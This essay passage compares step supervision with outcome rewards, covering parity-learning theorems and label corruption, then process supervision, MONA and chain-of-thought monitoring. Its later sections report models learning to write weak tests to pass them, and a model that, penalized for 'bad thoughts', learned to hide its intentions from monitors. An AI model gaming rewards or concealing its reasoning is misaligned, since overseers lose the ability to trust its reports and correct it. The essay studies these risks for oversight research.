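These studies can't show whether outcome rewards would teach a large model steps that its pretraining didn't contain. DeepSeek writes that its base model had seen a large volume of reasoning in mathematical text and code, including some answers from OpenAI's models that other people had posted online. Its experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B removes part of this problem, because that model came out in August 2024, before the first reasoning model. But its training data still included ordinary worked solutions, as did that of the Llama models in Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments. Yue and colleagues' finding that trained models stay within the reach of their base models could likewise reflect a limit of outcome rewards, or it could mean that the base models already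 knew most of the steps these benchmarks require, leaving little for training to add.

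## The cost of knowing the decomposition in advance

Every theorem showing that step supervision makes a task learnable assumes training data in which someone has already written the correct steps. Language models got such data from textbooks and web pages, but if nobody has solved a task yet, there may be nobody who can write its steps.

### What the labeller has to know

The first label in the parity task is the product of two bits from the hidden subset, such as x₂x₃. To compute it, the labeller must know that positions 2 and 3 both belong to that subset. The intermediate labels of Wies and colleagues are all parities of parts of the subset, so filling in the whole tree requires knowing the whole subset. In the experiments, a program picks the hidden positions at random, builds the tree from them and multiplies the corresponding bits.

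The labels then reveal the secret almost directly. With 32 input bits and 20 random examples, the chance that any wrong pair of bits fits the first label is about 1 in 2,000.

In the circuit theorem, the labeller must have the program, because each label is a gate's output on a given input. If the function is pseudorandom, the labeller also needs the key.

The learner still has to generalize, because the labels cover only the training inputs. On 32-bit strings, the transformer of Wies and colleagues trained on about 47,000 labelled strings, out of 4.3 billion possible ones, and then had to answer on new strings without labels. To do this, it had to learn which earlier tokens each label depends on. But the labeller could have made this learning unnecessary by writing down the 16 positions.

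Step supervision is more useful when the labeller can carry out the steps but can't state a general rule. The people who wrote the solutions in GSM8K could solve each problem, though probably none of them could have written a program that solves all such problems. The theorems assume the labels are given, so they apply equally to labels from people and labels from a program running a circuit. But people write coarser steps. An expert who jumps from the question to the diagnosis hasn't supplied steps that each depend on only a few earlier tokens. A program can log all its intermediate values with little extra computation, so step labels are easiest to get for functions that somebody has already programmed.

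### How much of the decomposition is enough

A single extra label can be enough to make parity learnable if it gives the number of 1s in the hidden subset, which partly answers the question Wies and colleagues left open. But the labeller must still know every position in the subset to count those 1s.

A labeller who knows only some of the positions can still help. Suppose the subset contains 16 of 32 bits and the labeller knows 12 of them. The tree for those 12 bits ends in their product, which the learner can multiply by the answer to get the parity of the remaining four bits. Those four lie among the other 20 positions.

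| Hidden positions the labeller knows | Unknown positions | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 1 |
| 15 | 1 among 17 | 17 |
| 12 | 4 among 20 | 4,845 |
| 8 | 8 among 24 | 735,471 |
| 0 | 16 among 32 | 601,080,390 |

The cost of knowing the decomposition in advance depends more on the largest gap between labelled values than on the number of labels. How large a gap a network can bridge varies with the task. Barak and colleagues' networks learned parities of four bits out of 20 from answers alone, so they could bridge a gap of that size. In He and colleagues' task on rearrangements of five objects, accuracy fell to chance when only every other running result was left out.

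The labeller doesn't have to write steps for every example. Tsilivis and colleagues needed steps for only a small share of the data, as long as that share was enough for the model to learn the method.

### Wrong steps

Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, analyse what happens when some of the labels are wrong. They train a one-layer transformer like Kim and Suzuki's on the parity tree with teacher forcing, and flip the signs of some partial results in the data.

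The transformer finds the right pair of inputs for a label because the product of the label and those two inputs is +1 in every example. Flipping one of these three values changes the product to −1, and flipping two restores it to +1. If q is the share of examples in which an odd number of the three values is wrong, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2q and vanishes at q = ½. Yin and colleagues prove that when the training strings are balanced, training succeeds for large enough inputs exactly when q stays below ½ by a small margin at every step.

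From this they conclude that the method tolerates very little label corruption. A subset of k bits has k − 1 labels per example, and flipping half of the labels at a single step is enough to break the chain. That is 1/(2(k − 1)) of all labels, or 0.8% when k is 64.

But this figure is the smallest amount of corruption that can break training, and it applies only when all the errors fall on one step. Errors spread evenly over the labels do much less damage. If each label is wrong independently with probability r, the signal at the upper levels of the tree is (1 − 2r)³ times its normal size. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the signal.

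| Share of labels wrong | Signal left | Examples needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 51% | 4 times |
| 25% | 12.5% | 64 times |
| 40% | 0.8% | 16,000 times |

A careless labeller therefore mostly costs data, while one who consistently misunderstands a single step can make the task unlearnable.

Yin and colleagues tested seven patterns of corruption on 128-bit inputs with a subset of 64 bits. Flipping the labels at the first two steps 40% of the time caused a high loss even on balanced data, although the theorem allows this much corruption. They explain that the theorem holds only for astronomically long inputs. Another likely reason is that little signal remains, since the label that combines the two steps keeps only 4% of its signal if their flips are independent.

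Language models seem to learn school mathematics well even from solutions with wrong steps. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports training on 30,000 worked solutions, some with deleted or incorrect steps. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed within a narrow range even when half of the solutions were corrupted. This doesn't contradict the parity result. If half of the solutions each have one wrong step out of ten, only 5% of the steps are wrong, and they don't all occur at the same place. In the parity calculation, errors like these would less than double the data needed. A pretrained model has also already seen many correct solutions, so it may not need to learn the steps from these examples.

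### Labels that carry no information

Correct labels can also fail to help if the training inputs are badly chosen. Yin and colleagues mix balanced strings with strings whose hidden bits are either all +1 or all −1. In the latter, the product of any two hidden bits is +1, so every partial result and the answer are also +1.

Strings in which the subset's bits always agree reveal which bits belong to the subset, but not which two bits belong to which label. Training on the steps always fails if the data contain only these strings. In a mixture, as the share of balanced strings falls, the right pair's advantage over other hidden bits shrinks at least proportionally, so a model trained on one-quarter balanced strings gets at most a quarter of the usual signal. In the experiments, loss also got worse as that share fell.

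Yin and colleagues prove that, on a mixture, a one-layer transformer can learn the same parity from answers alone in a single update. They present this as a surprising case where step supervision does worse than direct training. However, the comparison favours direct training because the directly trained model's output function, cos(kπx/2), already converts the average x of the k hidden bits into their parity, so the model only has to find the bits. The model trained on steps has a function for multiplying two bits, so it also has to find the pairs.

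Skewed data helped in a similar way when easy strings replaced step labels. The same data can therefore make answers more informative and steps less informative. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, their results cover only parity and this decomposition, and another set of steps might be affected differently. The school mathematics study found only mild changes in accuracy when the training problems differed from the test problems in topic, complexity or the size of the answers. Unlike the skewed strings, those differences don't make every step the same.

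### Solutions without the dead ends

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025) argue in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* that even a complete set of correct steps may leave out something the learner needs. A finished solution contains the steps that worked but not the search that found them. A model that imitates finished solutions doesn't learn to notice a mistake and go back, and after its first mistake it is working from text unlike any in its training data.

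Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and at each step two continuations look equally promising until the model tries them. The training data always show the right one, but nothing in the preceding text indicates which one is right, so a model trained by imitation can only guess. A model that guesses at every step completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If it can recognize a wrong choice immediately and try the other, it needs to try at most 40 continuations.

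Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a learner that searches in this way, with a validator that judges whether the current path is still sound and a procedure for backing up when it isn't. They prove that it can learn efficiently from worked solutions where existing methods fail, under two assumptions they consider mild. The approach relies less on the steps and more on the validator, which has to recognize errors partway through a solution. For parity with a hidden subset, nobody could build such a validator without knowing the subset, because a wrong partial result looks just like a right one.

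### The case for supervising process

Who can supply the steps also matters for AI safety. In the post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought (2022), a non-profit research organization, argued for training systems on their steps. It describes a process-based system as one whose task decomposition people can understand and whose reasoning steps are supervised directly. An outcome-based system is optimized end to end, with supervision of the final results.

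One of its examples is a system that advises a company. An outcome-based adviser would train on business returns and learn whatever decisions look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser would imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. An intermediate system could imitate human decisions but use an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among options that look about equally good.

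Ought gives two reasons for supervising process rather than outcomes. In the short term, it lets people apply machine learning where they can't observe outcomes, for example in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long term, it avoids catastrophes caused by systems that learn to game the measure of success.

The first reason applies when the answer is unavailable but a person can judge whether the reasoning is sensible, as with a forecast for 2060. Step supervision is valuable there even if the task would be easy to learn from answers. Parity is the opposite case, because the answers are freely available and the steps are secret. The second reason doesn't depend on learnability. Developers may not want a model to learn a task from outcomes, even when it easily could.

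Overseers may not know the right steps once a system is more capable than they are. If the adviser finds a good strategy that its supervisor can't follow, process supervision discourages it. Likewise, an overseer who doesn't know the hidden subset can check every answer but can't say which bits to multiply.

### Overseeing steps one doesn't know

One proposal is to ask people to approve steps, which is easier than producing them. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky brought the idea to wider attention, citing Ought and mainly crediting the researcher Paul Christiano. Since 2025, a version of it has also been called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). An overseer rewards each step based on whether it seems likely to lead to a good outcome, and training doesn't pass any later success back to earlier steps.

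Suppose a model first writes the tests for a program and then the program. If it is rewarded when the program passes the tests, it can learn to write weak tests, because they are easier to pass. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on the overseer's judgment of them. The overseer doesn't have to detect a plan to exploit weak tests, because the model isn't rewarded for making one.

MONA removes an incentive to deceive, but it doesn't give the overseer knowledge they lack. A good step that the overseer doesn't recognize earns no reward, so the system may end up less capable than one trained on outcomes. Whether this is a serious loss depends on how much better people are at recognizing good steps than at finding them. They are often much better at recognizing them in mathematics, but no better in parity problems.

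Recursive decomposition aims to split a hard question into smaller ones until a person can judge each piece. The circuit theorem gives some reason to think this can work, because every efficiently computable function breaks down into gates simple enough for anyone to check. But the theorem shows only that such a decomposition exists, and for a function nobody has programmed, someone still has to find it.

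A supervisor must know the decomposition to judge whether an intermediate step is the right one, even when the step's value is easy to check. For example, anyone can confirm that x₅x₇ = −1 in a given string, but only someone who knows the subset can tell whether x₅x₇ was the right product to compute.

The number of pieces is another problem. The full record of a thousand-step computation has about a million entries, and a person checking one per second would need more than 11 days to check them all. Checking a random 1% of the entries would miss a single wrong one 99 times out of 100.

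A learned step grader, like the one Lightman and colleagues trained, could do this checking and extend a limited number of human judgements to many new solutions. In its announcement of their results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI suggested that process supervision might turn out both more capable and better aligned than outcome supervision, but said it was unknown how far the results would generalize beyond mathematics. The results also come from problems that people can solve. A grader for steps beyond human ability would have to generalize from easier steps, and nobody could confirm that it did.

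### When the written steps earn the reward

Ought's argument leaves out a drawback of process supervision. If a model's reward depends on how its reasoning reads, it may learn to write reasoning that reads well while it does something else. Overseers would then lose a source of information about what the model is doing.

*Chain of thought monitoring* means reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, calls this method promising but imperfect. It warns that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter said opinion had moved far from a couple of years earlier, when, in the commenter's view, safety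 researchers agreed that training on process should take priority over training on outcomes. The commenter's examples included the papers by Uesato and Lightman and their colleagues. Other researchers remember less agreement.

The two positions concern different texts, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model can submit steps for grading, such as the lines of a solution or a proposed business decision, and also write reasoning that nobody grades. The positions conflict when the reasoning itself is graded.

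The danger also depends on whether the model needs its written steps to solve the task. In the long parity tasks it does, so rewarding the running products can't easily make them differ from the model's real computation. A model that can solve a task without writing anything can write whatever steps earn approval, even if they don't reflect how it solved the task.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised against rewarding reasoning for sounding nice, after finding that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" mostly taught it to hide its intentions. In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It set out initial guidelines for this documentation, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.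 One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

Such a rule can be broken by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought in part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. It concluded that this probably hadn't made the models' reasoning less informative. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Limited, accidental grading therefore needn't do visible harm, but this isn't evidence that rewarding the reasoning on purpose would be safe.

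Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not keep it monitorable either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything and how well they can control what they write. Reasoning without writing improved with base models that predict text better and with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

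A commenter on *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* proposes that at each step the model reason freely about how to win approval, then submit one finished step to a grader that doesn't score the reasoning. The model would get no reward for plans that span several steps, as under MONA, and a separate monitor could read the reasoning to catch tricks within a single step. The grader would still need to be able to distinguish good steps from bad ones.
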